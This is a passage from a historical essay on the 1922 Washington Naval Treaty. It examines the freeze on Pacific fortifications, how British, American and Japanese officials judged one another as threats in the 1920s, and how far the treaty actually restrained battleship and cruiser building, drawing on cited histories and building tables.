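The islands were already vulnerable before the treaty, however. According to Braisted, American naval planners in 1919 and 1920 expected both Guam and the Philippines to fall long before the fleet arrived. Pell records that in 1936 Admiral William Standley, the head of American naval operations, pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years and failed to fortify them. The treaty covered only fourteen of those years. General Stanley Embick added that the Army considered the islands indefensible. But the freeze made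 this weakness harder to correct. The Joint Army and Navy Board, which coordinated the two services' plans, had argued in 1920 that a secure base at Guam would allow American forces in the Philippines to deter an attack.

A harder objection to answer is that the freeze would help an expansionist Japan as much as a defensive one. John Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, judges that the exchange of bases for ships gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Even Japan's defensive strategy of 1918 was to capture the American base on Luzon and then wait for the American fleet to come to the rescue. A poorly fortified Luzon made this easier, whether Japan wanted to hold what it had or to take more.

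In 1922 the United States expected other treaties to restrain Japan. Norman Davis told the 1936 meeting that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead. He had a point, but he exaggerated that superiority, since an American fleet without a base in the western Pacific had never been superior off the coast of Japan. Japan seized Manchuria with an army already on the mainland. A base at Guam might have allowed Washington to make a stronger threat, but it could not have stopped those troops directly.

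### Would the United States have built the bases?

Thomas Buckley, also writing in Goldstein and Maurer, thinks the Harding administration was right to conclude that neither Congress nor the public would support a full battleship programme together with new fortifications in the Pacific. The navy had never been able to get enough money for a main base at Guam or in the Philippines. If it was never going to get that money, the Americans gave up little by agreeing to the article, and Japan received protection it already had.

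In 1921 Japan could not rule out that the United States would build up its Pacific bases. In July 1920 the American Joint Board had listed a fleet base at Guam as a priority, ranked below a fleet base in Hawaii and smaller bases at Guam and Cavite, near Manila. That October Tokyo obtained a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. Even if Congress refused the money year after year, it might change its mind in a crisis. The freeze protected Japan against this, at least until the treaty ended.

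The American navy's conduct after 1922 suggests that both the treaty and a shortage of money held it back. In May 1922 the Joint Board ruled that Article XIX did not restrict mobile forces, but that the services should strictly obey it on shore facilities and fortifications. Planners then looked for substitutes for fixed bases. A secret annex of December 1923 described a portable base, with floating docks and other equipment that the navy could tow or ship across the ocean once a war had begun. The treaty allowed the navy to build this equipment in peacetime.

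The most important item was a floating dock big enough for a battleship, which would take eighteen months to build. In July 1924 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, called it "the all important essential" for a move to Asian waters. No treaty prevented the navy from acquiring one, but the General Board refused to put a dock ahead of new ships. In 1928 the planners still had to postpone an attack on Amami-Oshima until about 450 days after mobilization, because the navy would first have to build a large dock and move it to the Philippines.

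The freeze also encouraged the United States to build ships better suited to crossing the Pacific, as admirals tried to make up for the missing bases with longer range. In 1925 Edward Eberle, the chief of naval operations, recommended modernized battleships, longer-range submarines, more aircraft carriers and large cruisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That summer Admiral Robert Coontz took 56 vessels, including twelve battleships, from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand, roughly the distance from Pearl Harbor to Manila. He hailed the cruise as proof that the fleet could sustain itself far from home. The cruise was a weaker test than he claimed, since the ships faced no attack and had friendly ports waiting for them, but it is unlikely to have reassured the Japanese government.

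Japanese officers disagreed about the bargain. Katō Tomosaburō thought it made the 60 per cent ratio acceptable. His subordinate Katō Kanji never accepted the ratio, and the defence policy of February 1923, which reflected his views, called a clash with the United States inevitable. The freeze had reduced the American fleet's capabilities in the western Pacific, but it had not changed this faction's view of American intentions.

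### Did Singapore undo the freeze?

Britain used its exemption to develop Singapore into the main base for defending its empire in the Far East. This opened only a limited gap in the freeze, because Singapore is nearly 3,000 miles from Japan's main ports. If a fleet could operate 2,000 miles from its base, one at Singapore could fight in the waters off Hong Kong or the Philippines but not off Japan. Britain also planned to send its main fleet there only in a crisis, and did not formally open the naval base until February 1938, after Article XIX had lapsed.

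An Anglo-American alliance would have made Singapore more threatening to Japan. The American planners of 1922 noted that their fleet could sail directly to the western Pacific if Britain let it use Singapore. But Roosevelt thought it "dangerous in the extreme" to count on a foreign base, and by 1928 the planners expected Britain to try hard to stay neutral. Singapore therefore weakened the freeze in the South China Sea but did little to bring a hostile fleet closer to Japan.

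### After the clause lapsed

In 1936 Britain proposed to keep Article XIX as a separate agreement. According to Pell, Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office first told Davis that without it there would be great pressure in England to fortify Hong Kong, which might lead Japan to fortify Formosa. The British later wanted to amend the article so they could fortify Hong Kong. The Americans saw that Japan might take a refusal to renew as a sign of hostility, but they declined. They had accepted the freeze as part of a general settlement, and Japan had just walked out of the naval talks.

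*Japan's Attitude* (Papers Past), a December 1936 report from Tokyo, said Japan would reject renewal of the freeze and ask for a new agreement suited to changed conditions. Japan complained that the old one had stopped it from fortifying islands within 500 miles of its shores while leaving the United States free to fortify Hawaii. The treaty article expired on 31 December, and the British government confirmed the following July that each country could now fortify its own islands as it saw fit (Hansard, 1937).

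The United States did little with this freedom at Guam. A navy board recommended a major air and submarine base there in December 1938, but two months later the House of Representatives refused $5 million to improve the harbour. The refusal supports Buckley's view of what Congress would have paid for in the 1920s. But opponents argued that the work would provoke Japan, so a base at Guam still mattered as a threat. The navy began building an air base on Wake Island in 1941 and had not finished it when war came.

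Guam surrendered on 10 December 1941, two days after the first Japanese air raids. The forts at the mouth of Manila Bay held out until May 1942, longer than the 90 days Army officers had predicted in 1928, but no fleet came to relieve them.

The Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor had gathered at an anchorage in the Kuriles, one of the island groups that Article XIX had once covered. They did not need a forward base, because they refuelled from tankers at sea and went home after the raid. The American navy had practised a similar attack in 1932, when planes from two of its carriers struck Oahu during an exercise.

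## Did the naval powers fear one another less in the 1920s?

William Braisted explains in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer that the imaginary enemy holding Hawaii in the American exercise of 1932 was a coalition closely resembling Britain and Japan. The alliance between those countries had ended nine years earlier, and that winter Washington and London were both trying to restrain Japan in China. The exercise is therefore a poor guide to whom American officers expected to fight, and many other naval records of the period are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

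They are still the best test of the prediction that the naval powers feared their rivals less, in private as well as in public, and that this fear fell most over the kinds of ship the treaties limited.

### What it means to fear a rival less

Threat perception is a state's judgement of how dangerous another state is. It combines a belief about the rival's intentions, an estimate of the rival's strength, and a degree of confidence in both. Any of these can change without the others.

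Suppose a naval staff expects a rival to have 15 cruisers in five years but thinks it could have anywhere from 10 to 20. A cautious staff will ask for enough ships to face 20. If it then learns the number will be 15, it can ask for fewer, although its best guess has not changed and it trusts the rival no more than before. If it learns the number will be 20, it is just as certain but has no reason to relax. The British claim to 70 cruisers had this effect on the Americans in 1927.

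If the naval powers became less uncertain about one another, their records should therefore show narrower forecasts of rival fleets and less disagreement about what a rival wanted. Officials who became less afraid of a rival should have lowered their estimates of the chance of war, or decided to move ships away from the rival's ocean. If the treaties caused these changes, officials should have given them as a reason, or at least changed their minds soon after the treaties took effect.

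### Papers written to win an argument

Officials usually wrote about the danger of war when they wanted something. According to Hall, the Admiralty sent its draft budget to the Treasury each December, and the two had to agree on it before the figures went to Parliament in February. Winston Churchill, as chancellor, wrote his best-known letter about Japan on 15 December 1924. A file of his papers from that winter, held at the Churchill Archives Centre, covers the threat of Japan together with the navy's budget and sailors' marriage allowances.

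Armed services also plan for wars they consider unlikely. Braisted notes that American army planners liked the idea of a war with Britain because the risk of an invasion justified plans for a mass army. The Japanese navy had called the United States its "hypothetical enemy" since 1907. Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, shows that Japanese naval strategists applied the term to the strongest possible opponent, "whether friendly or hostile", although *The Chinese “Hypothetical Enemy”* defines it as a country with which war seems probable fairly soon. Asada calls the America of 1907 a "budgetary enemy" that helped the navy justify new ships.

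The most useful papers are those in which an official's judgement did not help his own case, as when an admiral wrote that war was unlikely.

Historians also disagree about how far foreign threats drove policy. Ernest May's foreword to the same book describes Roger Dingman as stressing domestic politics. On that view, a minister might have called Japan harmless mainly because voters wanted lower taxes. John Ferris, in the summary on Global Maritime History, treats arms limitation as a way for the Royal Navy to protect interests that the Americans were challenging. If he is right, Britain signed the 1922 treaty partly because it still saw the United States as a rival.

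### Britain and the danger from Japan

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. This Ten Year Rule concerned spending and was not really a forecast. It came more than two years before the Washington treaties, so they cannot have inspired it. Ferris has argued that it had little effect on the services before the middle of the decade. In 1928, at Churchill's urging, the government made the ten-year period restart each day, and it dropped the rule only in 1932.

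The treaties better explain Australia's first reaction. George Pearce, its defence minister, had been a delegate in Washington. According to Michael Graham Fry's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, by April 1922 he had assured his department that there was no possibility of war in the Pacific for ten years, and Australia planned no new warships. The timing suggests that the conference had reassured him, though he was also defending a budget cut. E. L. Piesse, an Australian expert on Japan, still worried about the growth of its navy.

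The Washington treaties did not reassure the British Admiralty about Japan. In 1924, soon after the treaties on warships and the Pacific islands came into force, a new Labour government was considering whether to cancel the Singapore base. Lord Beatty reminded ministers that Japan had tried to stir up trouble in India during the war. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the historian Antony Best, that this experience should determine how far Britain could "trust her solemn undertakings".

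Churchill took over the Treasury that November and wanted to cut income tax, while the Admiralty wanted new cruisers, oil stocks and bases for a possible war in the Pacific. In his December letter to Baldwin, Churchill asked why there should be a war with Japan, and wrote that he did not believe there was "the slightest chance of it in our lifetime". Maurer (2012) uses the papers of both sides to reconstruct the dispute that followed.

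Churchill rejected any comparison between Japan and pre-1914 Germany. Germany had threatened Britain from across the North Sea, whereas Japan was on the other side of the world. He thought the United States would probably join Britain's side if Japan attacked the empire, and that Japan would strike only if Britain was already in trouble elsewhere, which is roughly what happened in 1941.

The Admiralty based its argument on Japan's economic needs. Japan had a growing population and few raw materials, and the British Dominions and the United States restricted Japanese immigration. Naval planners expected these pressures to produce a policy of "penetration, expansion and aggression". Japan's elections, party governments and military cuts did not change their minds, and Maurer writes that its adherence to the Washington treaties did not either. Bridgeman asked whether the Foreign Office could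 rule out a wave of anti-European feeling that would bring a militarist government to power in Tokyo, and his concern proved closer to the events of the 1930s than Churchill's forecast.

Churchill and Beatty apparently disagreed little about which ships Japan had. Churchill counted 43 British cruisers less than ten years old against 20 Japanese ones. Beatty was more concerned with their guns, since Japan was building cruisers with 8-inch guns and Britain's existing cruisers had none larger than 7.5-inch. Both were right, and more exact figures would not have settled the quarrel, which was mainly about what Japan would do and how much warning Britain would have.

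The Foreign Office, which Churchill asked for support, was more neutral because it had no ships to buy and no taxes to cut, though diplomats have their own reasons to expect diplomacy to succeed. Its paper "The Improbability of War in the Pacific" suggested that Japan had learned from Germany, which had lost by war what it could probably have gained by peaceful trade. One official, F. T. Ashton-Gwatkin, wrote that a Japanese attack on Britain and the United States would be "national harakiri". His senior colleague Victor Wellesley believed that Japan wanted to dominate the Far East to keep others out, and had no plans to attack them. He thought it would be "both provocative and dangerous" for Britain to build ships against Japan, because he feared it would create the security dilemma that the Admiralty assumed already existed.

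The dispute came to a head in July 1925. A letter from London to the Australian government, published by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, described it as a personal struggle between Churchill and Bridgeman, with Beatty supplying Bridgeman's "thunder". The British government built new cruisers but would not pay for everything the Admiralty wanted.

In the papers Maurer quotes, Churchill and the Foreign Office thought war unlikely because of distance, Japan's poverty and the strength of the countries it would have to fight. Neither cited the treaties as a reason in those papers. By the late 1920s Churchill was declaring that "Beatty's Japanese bogey has completely collapsed", but he had always said it would. The Admiralty's fear of Japan does not seem to have fallen. The Foreign Office was calm in the mid-1920s, but it is hard to show that it had been much more afraid in 1921.

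### Britain and the United States

British and American officials were probably more suspicious of each other in 1919 than at any time in the following seven years. That July, Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House wrote in a letter, quoted by Hall, that relations were taking on "the same character as that of England and Germany before the war". The 1922 treaty ended the competition in battleships that had caused much of this suspicion.

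Fear returned with the dispute over cruisers. During the Geneva conference of 1927, Churchill told the Cabinet that it was right to go on calling war with the United States unthinkable, but that "everyone knows that this is not true". Brian McKercher, in Goldstein and Maurer, thinks Churchill took a hard line partly to raise his standing among Conservatives. Even so, Churchill had earlier dismissed the danger from Japan to save money, and he was now warning of danger from the United States, which Britain could not afford to outbuild.

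The Washington treaty changed what the British worried about, but they remained unsure whether they could trust the Americans until the negotiations of 1929 and 1930, when Britain lowered its own demands.

### American plans and American estimates

American leaders regarded the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance as a great gain, but it barely changed their war planners' estimates of whether Britain and Japan would help each other against the United States. In October 1920, when the alliance was still in force, a young planner, Holloway Frost, thought it "practically certain" that Japan would join in at once if the United States went to war with Britain. In March 1924, seven months after the alliance ended, the navy's War Plans Division still "expected" Japan to join Britain in such a war. The planners thought British help for Japan improbable in 1920 and merely possible in 1924.

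Where a navy stations its ships is better evidence of its fears than its war plans are, because keeping a fleet in one ocean leaves the other coast weaker. In 1919 the U.S. Navy put half its battleships in the Pacific. By 1924 it had its twelve most powerful battleships there and six older ones in the Atlantic. Planners gave first priority to a war with Japan because they considered relations with Japan "more acute" than those with Britain. These deployments suggest that the navy had become less worried about Britain relative to Japan, but not necessarily less worried overall.

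War Plan Orange, the American plan for fighting Japan, became more cautious during the decade. The 1924 version required the navy to assemble a force at Hawaii within ten days that was 50% stronger than the Japanese fleet, along with 50,000 troops, ready for a possible dash to Manila. Army planners protested in December 1926 that nobody had worked out what would happen after the fleet arrived. The January 1929 version allowed 60 days to assemble the fleet, which could cross the ocean only with the president's approval, and called for the army to mobilise as many as 1.2 million men. These changes reflect the planners' acceptance that they could not count on holding Manila Bay until the fleet arrived, and are not evidence of growing trust in Japan.

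The estimate that army and navy planners wrote for this revision in January 1928 is more revealing. They listed several possible causes of war, including China, immigration and the security of the Philippines, but thought Japan would not risk war unless Britain was "seriously involved elsewhere" or had promised not to interfere. The officers were asking for a large war plan and had little to gain by writing this, so they probably believed it. They gave Britain's position as the reason for Japan's caution and did not mention the naval treaty.

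After the powers had spent six years meeting and exchanging information, American planners were still very uncertain about other countries' intentions. They believed France had made a secret pact with Japan, and they wanted to keep 500,000 troops at home to watch the Canadian border in case Britain opposed American operations.

The treaty did more to improve American estimates of Japan's strength. Munson reports that before the Washington conference the Office of Naval Intelligence admitted that it could not tell how many ships Japan was building. By November 1921 the Americans knew how far Japan's eight-eight plan had progressed, so the uncertainty was probably greater for smaller ships and later years. The treaty then made the largest ships easy to count, though intelligence officers assumed that every signatory would cheat.

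Some of their confidence was misplaced. American reports blamed inefficiency in the Japanese fleet on "a lack of mechanical genius" and predicted that Japan would have difficulty training pilots. Officers who believed this had less reason to fear Japan's navy, but only because of prejudice. Their counts of Japanese ships also did not measure how well the Japanese had learned to use them.

The clearest effect of a treaty on American perceptions came in 1930. According to Braisted, after the London conference succeeded, Britain practically disappeared as a possible enemy from naval planners' estimates. The army and navy finished a defensive plan for war with Britain that year, but they never completed one for war with Britain and Japan together. In October the General Board praised the new treaty, writing that it "aims at the maintenance of world peace by establishing a balance of world power".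 But the Board added that the balance would fail unless each navy had the ships the treaty allowed, and it was asking Congress to pay for the American ones.

Civilians were less fearful. Andrade judges that relations with Japan had been especially good since 1925, and that Japan's approval of the London treaty persuaded many Americans that relations would stay good. On 12 September 1931, six days before Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, Will Wood, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, told reporters after meeting President Hoover that "no wars are in sight".

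### Japan's policy of 1923 and its divided navy

Japan's defence policy of February 1923 predicted an inevitable clash with the United States and made that country the chief hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy. The army had previously put Russia first. The drafters accused the Americans of "economic invasion in China" and complained of prejudice against Japanese immigrants.

They wrote this even though the freeze on Pacific bases had just made an American attack harder. That makes the policy the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that naval limits also create trust.

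But not all of Japan's leaders shared the drafters' view. The army and navy staffs agreed on the policy before consulting Katō Tomosaburō, who had led the delegation to Washington and was now prime minister. He was seriously ill and consented reluctantly.

When Katō died that August, the American admiral William Pratt sent a letter of condolence to Rear Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō, who had been Katō's aide in Washington. Pratt wrote that he had believed the two countries could settle any misunderstanding while Katō was in charge. Pratt had nothing obvious to gain from the letter, and it shows that the conference did create some personal trust between the navies, though Pratt trusted Katō more than the treaty.

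The Japanese navy had by then begun to split. Katō Tomosaburō's followers, who held several of the main posts in the Navy Ministry, supported the treaties. Their opponents were strongest in the Naval General Staff and the fleet, and looked to Vice Admiral Katō Kanji for leadership. On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, a witness saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting that for him war with America "starts now".

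These officers resented the treaty itself. It ended many of their careers, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Katō Kanji took command of the main fleet in December 1926 and tried to make up for the ratio with relentless night training. After four of his cruisers collided in the dark in August 1927, with 120 casualties, he told his commanders to train even harder. He had also seen the American fleet's 1925 voyage to Australia as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan.

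The other side made its case in a confidential report of September 1928. The navy minister had asked a committee under Nomura to prepare for the next naval conference, and most of its members supported arms limitation. They wrote that relations with America had "so greatly improved" since the Washington conference that no remaining dispute was serious enough to cause a war. They judged the 1922 treaty "on the whole advantageous" because it held two much richer countries to a fixed ratio of battleships.

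The committee's report comes closer than any other document to crediting the treaties. The committee dated the improvement from the conference, but it valued the treaty for limiting American building, not for notices or consultation. A dissenting opinion attached to the report held that competition for the China market must end in war.

Fear of America fell among some Japanese naval officers in the 1920s and rose among others, and the Washington Treaty contributed to both changes. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) describes a decade that only seemed tranquil, while opposition to arms limitation grew within the Naval General Staff. Asada had earlier thought, like most historians, that the treaty's supporters represented the Japanese navy's orthodox view.

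### Other reasons for calm

Governments had several reasons to worry less about Japan in the mid-1920s. In September 1923 an earthquake devastated Tokyo and Yokohama and killed perhaps 140,000 people. The British naval attaché reported that the Japanese navy would not finish repairing its facilities and replacing lost stores until 1934. The British ambassador, Sir Charles Eliot, noted that Japan's finance minister was holding back both the army and the navy. Ashton-Gwatkin concluded from this that Japan was becoming less warlike, although being poorer did not necessarily make its aims more peaceful.

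Shidehara Kijūrō, Japan's foreign minister from 1924 to 1927 and again from 1929, avoided intervention in China and sought good relations with Washington. The United States was Japan's largest trading partner, and most of the powers had war debts to pay or collect.

The timing slightly favours these explanations. In September 1922 American planners were still preparing to stop Japan from establishing "suzerainty" in the Far East, and Japan adopted its new defence policy five months later. If the treaty's terms had been enough to reassure anyone, fear should have fallen in 1922 and 1923. The calmer papers date from late 1924 onwards, after the earthquake and Shidehara's appointment. However, the treaty took effect only in August 1923, and navies had until early 1925 to finish disposing of their old ships, so officials who waited to see whether others complied would have changed their minds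 at about the time the calmer papers appeared.

The American immigration act of 1924 was also a new cause of alarm. It excluded the Japanese, who had already failed in 1919 to get a statement of racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant. Oh (2025) looks to Japan's orthodox ideas about foreign policy to explain why it stayed in the naval system until 1930 despite these humiliations. Japanese staffs had already complained of discrimination the year before the act, but the act gave Katō Kanji's supporters a good argument. Japan still kept to the battleship ratio, either because the treaty was more durable than its critics thought or because Japan could not afford to leave it.

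### Battleships and cruisers

Comparing types of ship avoids some of these difficulties, because an earthquake or a friendly foreign minister should have reduced fear of a country's battleships and cruisers equally.

In 1921 the Admiralty's forecasts of danger were about battleships. By 1925 Beatty was worried about Japanese cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. In its report, Nomura's committee also distinguished between the two. It was content with 60 per cent of American strength in battleships, but called 70 per cent "absolutely necessary" in cruisers and other smaller warships. Late in 1929 the operations division of the Naval General Staff wrote that the long range of the new 10,000-ton cruisers had "seemingly reduced" the Pacific to "an American lake".

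The evidence therefore fits the prediction that fear would fall most for the ships the treaty limited. Officers in the same navy, at the same time, worried less about those ships than about the ones it did not limit, which a general improvement in relations cannot explain. The freeze on Pacific bases helps to explain why Japan accepted the battleship ratio, but the freeze was part of the same treaty.

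It is less clear that the Washington treaty reduced fear overall. Cruisers became important partly because governments could not build more battleships, so some of the old anxiety about battleships may have shifted to cruisers. The 1930 London treaty then limited cruisers too. It calmed American planners about Britain, but it also gave Japan a better ratio in smaller warships, and the US Navy began to reconsider War Plan Orange within months.

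## Did the treaties restrain navies or record restraint already chosen?

A treaty's restraint on a navy is the number of ships the navy would have built without the treaty minus the number it actually built. Compliance depends only on whether the navy stayed within the treaty's limits, so it doesn't measure restraint. Suppose a treaty allows 20 cruisers and a navy complies by building 15. If the navy would otherwise have built 30, the treaty restrained it by 15 ships. If it would have built 15 anyway, the treaty made no difference. If it would have built only 10, but its admirals used the limit of 20 to persuade parliament that 15 was modest, the treaty added five ships.

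### The selection argument

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used this distinction against scholars who found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. They compared these scholars to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in a rival district that still supports music. She finds about as many in both, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

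They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their trade model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. On their figures, even the threat of ending the treaty permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

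Downs and colleagues call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, even though this reasoning suggests that a naval treaty without penalties should have been shallow. They also say it had the most compliance problems of any such agreement. They cite the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20 per cent over its announced size. They also cite the *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down after the limits had expired. Such cheating is evidence that a limit mattered, because a navy has little reason to understate a ship's weight unless the limit is stopping it from openly building the ship it wants.

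Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done without a treaty from either the situation when they signed it or the trend before that. By either measure, the 1922 treaty greatly reduced battleship building. The three largest navies were building or had ordered 26 new capital ships when the conference opened, and they finished only three of them as battleships. But if the money was about to run out, the earlier trend is a poor guide to what they would have built without the treaty.

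### What the treasuries would have paid for

Bruce Berkowitz argued in a study of arms control that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have stopped the battleship programmes anyway. John Maurer disputes this in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer.

Berkowitz's argument is strongest for Japan. Its naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow, and by then the navy probably accounted for about a third of all state spending. When Katō Tomosaburō, the architect of the eight-eight plan, heard of the American invitation, he said that there was "no chance" of building the fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan. The naval staff also considered smaller versions with eight battleships and four or six battlecruisers. Without a treaty, Japan would therefore have built fewer ships than it had planned, but it would probably still have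 built some.

Britain owed a huge war debt to American lenders, and David Lloyd George's government feared that paying for new warships would stop the economic recovery. Admiral John Jellicoe, who toured the empire in 1919 to survey its naval needs, recommended a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships, which would have cost about £14 million a year to run.

The United States could afford its ships, but Congress had to agree to pay for them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938) describes seven stages between a Navy Department proposal and the president's approval, which gave opponents many chances to cut the proposal. Harding evidently doubted that Congress would finish the 1916 programme. After dining with him in October 1921, Senator Lodge wrote in his diary that Harding felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built", but also needed to make an offer that would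 satisfy the public. Lodge expected Britain and Japan to refuse the offer and take the blame.

How much the treaty restrained the United States therefore depends on why there would have been no treaty. If Hughes had never called a conference, Congress might have left the ships unfinished. If the conference had met and failed, Harding would have had a good argument for finishing them.

Berkowitz's explanation fits the timing badly. Money was already short in 1920, yet the three governments were still building or ordering battleships in November 1921. Britain had tried holding back without a treaty. At the end of the war it cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, and in 1919 Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington, advised keeping the naval budget moderate, expecting the Americans to do the same. The United States and Japan kept building. In the winter of 1920–21 the British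 government reluctantly decided to compete.

Hardly anyone expected deep cuts from the Washington conference. The US Navy's General Board insisted on completing the 1916 programme under any agreement, and Beatty assumed the Americans would do so. Maurer thinks a "managed build-up" was much more likely than the cuts Hughes proposed. He compares such a build-up to the American–Soviet agreements of the 1970s, which left room for many new nuclear weapons.

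Before the conference, the British government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. It had asked Parliament for money for four. Under the treaty it built two, so the restraint on Britain depends on which of these plans it would have carried out:

| What Britain would have done without a treaty | New capital ships | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Built the larger programme | 12 | 10 |
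| Built the smaller programme | 8 | 6 |
| Built only the four ships of 1921 | 4 | 2 |
| Built nothing | 0 | −2 |

The last row shows what the purest form of Berkowitz's argument would imply, but this is hard to believe because the government had just asked for four ships.

### Half-built ships and smaller designs

The treaty's schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, lists thirteen unfinished American ships (seven battleships and six battlecruisers) for scrapping. Two of the battlecruisers became the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. According to Walsh's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944), the navy destroyed the other eleven along with nineteen older battleships. Fifteen of the older ships had designs that had been obsolete for well over a decade, so the navy would soon have discarded them anyway.

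The unfinished ships are better evidence of restraint, because a shortage of money hardly explains why a navy would scrap new ships, some of them well over half finished.

The treaty also made battleships smaller. The *Hood* displaced more than 40,000 tons, and twelve ships in the American programme were roughly as large. The four British ships cancelled in 1921–22 averaged 43,000 tons by the figures in Hughes's proposal. Britain instead built two ships designed to the limit of 35,000 tons, and Rockwell and Heffernan, in *Professional Notes*, still expected them to be the most formidable warships afloat. A treasury might also have wanted smaller ships, but it would have had no reason to choose exactly 35,000 tons. Japan's first battleship after the limits expired was nearly twice that size.

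Once Britain had finished its two ships, none of the three largest navies was spending money on new battleship hulls, but not all the savings went back to taxpayers. Papers Past's *Eyes on the Air* reports that the American naval appropriations bill of March 1928 was the largest since before the conference. It funded more aeroplanes, two airships, ten vessels already under construction and the modernisation of older ships. The committee that drafted it saw no prospect of naval costs falling.

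### Did the competition move to cruisers?

If the treaty pushed competition into smaller ships, navies should have built more of them after 1922 than they would have without it. The table combines four counts from the period. *Japan Building Unrestricted Warships* (Maritime History of the Great Lakes) reports the first, which comes from American naval intelligence. William Bridgeman gave the second to Parliament (Hansard, 1925). The third comes from Senator David Walsh, who wanted a larger American navy, and the fourth from Hansard's *Naval Armaments*.

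| Count | British Empire | United States | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships outside the treaty limits, in current programmes, 1922 | 8 | 52 | 140 | 33 | 24 |
| Cruisers laid down, November 1918 to April 1925 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| Destroyers laid down, same period | 4 | 94 | 54 | 24 | 21 |
| Submarines laid down, same period | 2 | 33 | 45 | 23 | 4 |
| Naval vessels laid down or funded, from the conference to January 1929 | 74 | 11 | 125 | 119 | 82 |
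| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines under construction, November 1931 | 25 | 15 | 17 | 47 | 50 |

The American figures show no general shift. According to Papers Past's *Naval Power*, the United States laid down only three submarines and no light cruisers between the conference and May 1924. Most of the American ships in the 1925 return must therefore date from before the treaty, when the navy was still working through its wartime orders. American building of smaller warships collapsed after 1922 and recovered only when Congress began to fund large cruisers.

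Japan built far more, but its programme of 140 ships in the year of the treaty probably rested largely on earlier plans. By May 1924 Japan had begun or ordered 11 cruisers, 24 destroyers and 22 submarines since the conference. These came to about 145,000 tons, half the tonnage of the new capital ships that Hughes had asked Japan to give up. Even if all these smaller ships were meant to replace battleships, which is unlikely, they made up for only part of what Japan lost.

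The treaty's effect on cruisers is easier to see in Britain. By November 1928 the British Empire had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers and was building six more (Hansard, 1928). In July 1930 the government told Parliament that it had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918 (Hansard, 1930). The Admiralty wanted many small cruisers, yet it had built only large ones. Hall thinks the treaty almost entirely determined the heavy cruiser's design, because each navy wanted the most powerful ship that did not count as a capital ship. Cruisers would probably have grown without the treaty, but navies would have had no reason to converge on 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

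Britain's thirteen large cruisers and two new battleships totalled about 200,000 tons, compared with the 344,000 tons that eight battleships the size of the cancelled ones would have totalled. Competition moved into cruisers, but on a smaller scale than the battleship race it replaced.

France built mainly destroyers and submarines. By July 1930 it had laid down about 92,000 tons of destroyers since 1918, three times the British total, and 61,000 tons of submarines, twice the British total (Hansard, 1930). France had accepted a low battleship ratio at Washington on condition that smaller ships stayed unlimited, so the treaty may have encouraged this building. But France's rivalry with Italy would have given it reason to build them anyway.

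### Limited and unlimited ships

Between the conference and January 1929, the five navies laid down only two battleships but laid down or funded about 400 other ships. This contrast exaggerates the treaty's effect, because governments had reasons to limit battleships rather than other types. Battleships were the most expensive ships, so finance ministers would have cut them first in any case. They were also the easiest to check from outside, which Coe and Vaynman give as the reason the powers limited them.

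The treaty let France and Italy lay down replacement battleships from 1927, but neither did so in the 1920s, and in November 1931 France had one planned and Italy none. Something other than the treaty held them back, most likely the expense. This supports Berkowitz, although neither country had a large battleship programme to stop in 1921.

One British budget allows a closer comparison between a type of ship at its treaty limit and another below it. In March 1932 the navy minister told Parliament that the London treaty prevented him from proposing more than three cruisers that year. The treaty allowed him two flotillas of destroyers, but he asked for one, to spread the work evenly (Hansard, 1932). The destroyer limit was therefore not restraining Britain. The cruiser limit may have been, but he also called three cruisers the normal replacement programme, so he might not have asked for a fourth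 even without the limit.

From 1930 until the limits expired at the end of 1936, Japan kept its smaller warships at the treaty level, while Britain and the United States stayed well below it for the first four years. Since Japan stopped right at the limit, it would probably have built more without one. Hall thinks the treaties hardly reduced Japan's strength after the first battleship cuts, because Japan evaded the later rules. This seems too strong. Hall also reports that Japan timed many of the ships in its 1931 and 1934 programmes for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired, which it would not have needed to do if it had felt free to ignore them.

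### Building after 1936

In July 1937 the US Navy Department published figures for Britain's current building, reported in Papers Past's *Naval Building*. They can be set beside the British figures for November 1931:

| Under construction for Britain | November 1931 | July 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 0 | 5 |
| Aircraft carriers | 0 | 5 |
| Cruisers | 4 | 21 |
| Destroyers and flotilla leaders | 14 | 46 |
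| Submarines | 7 | 19 |

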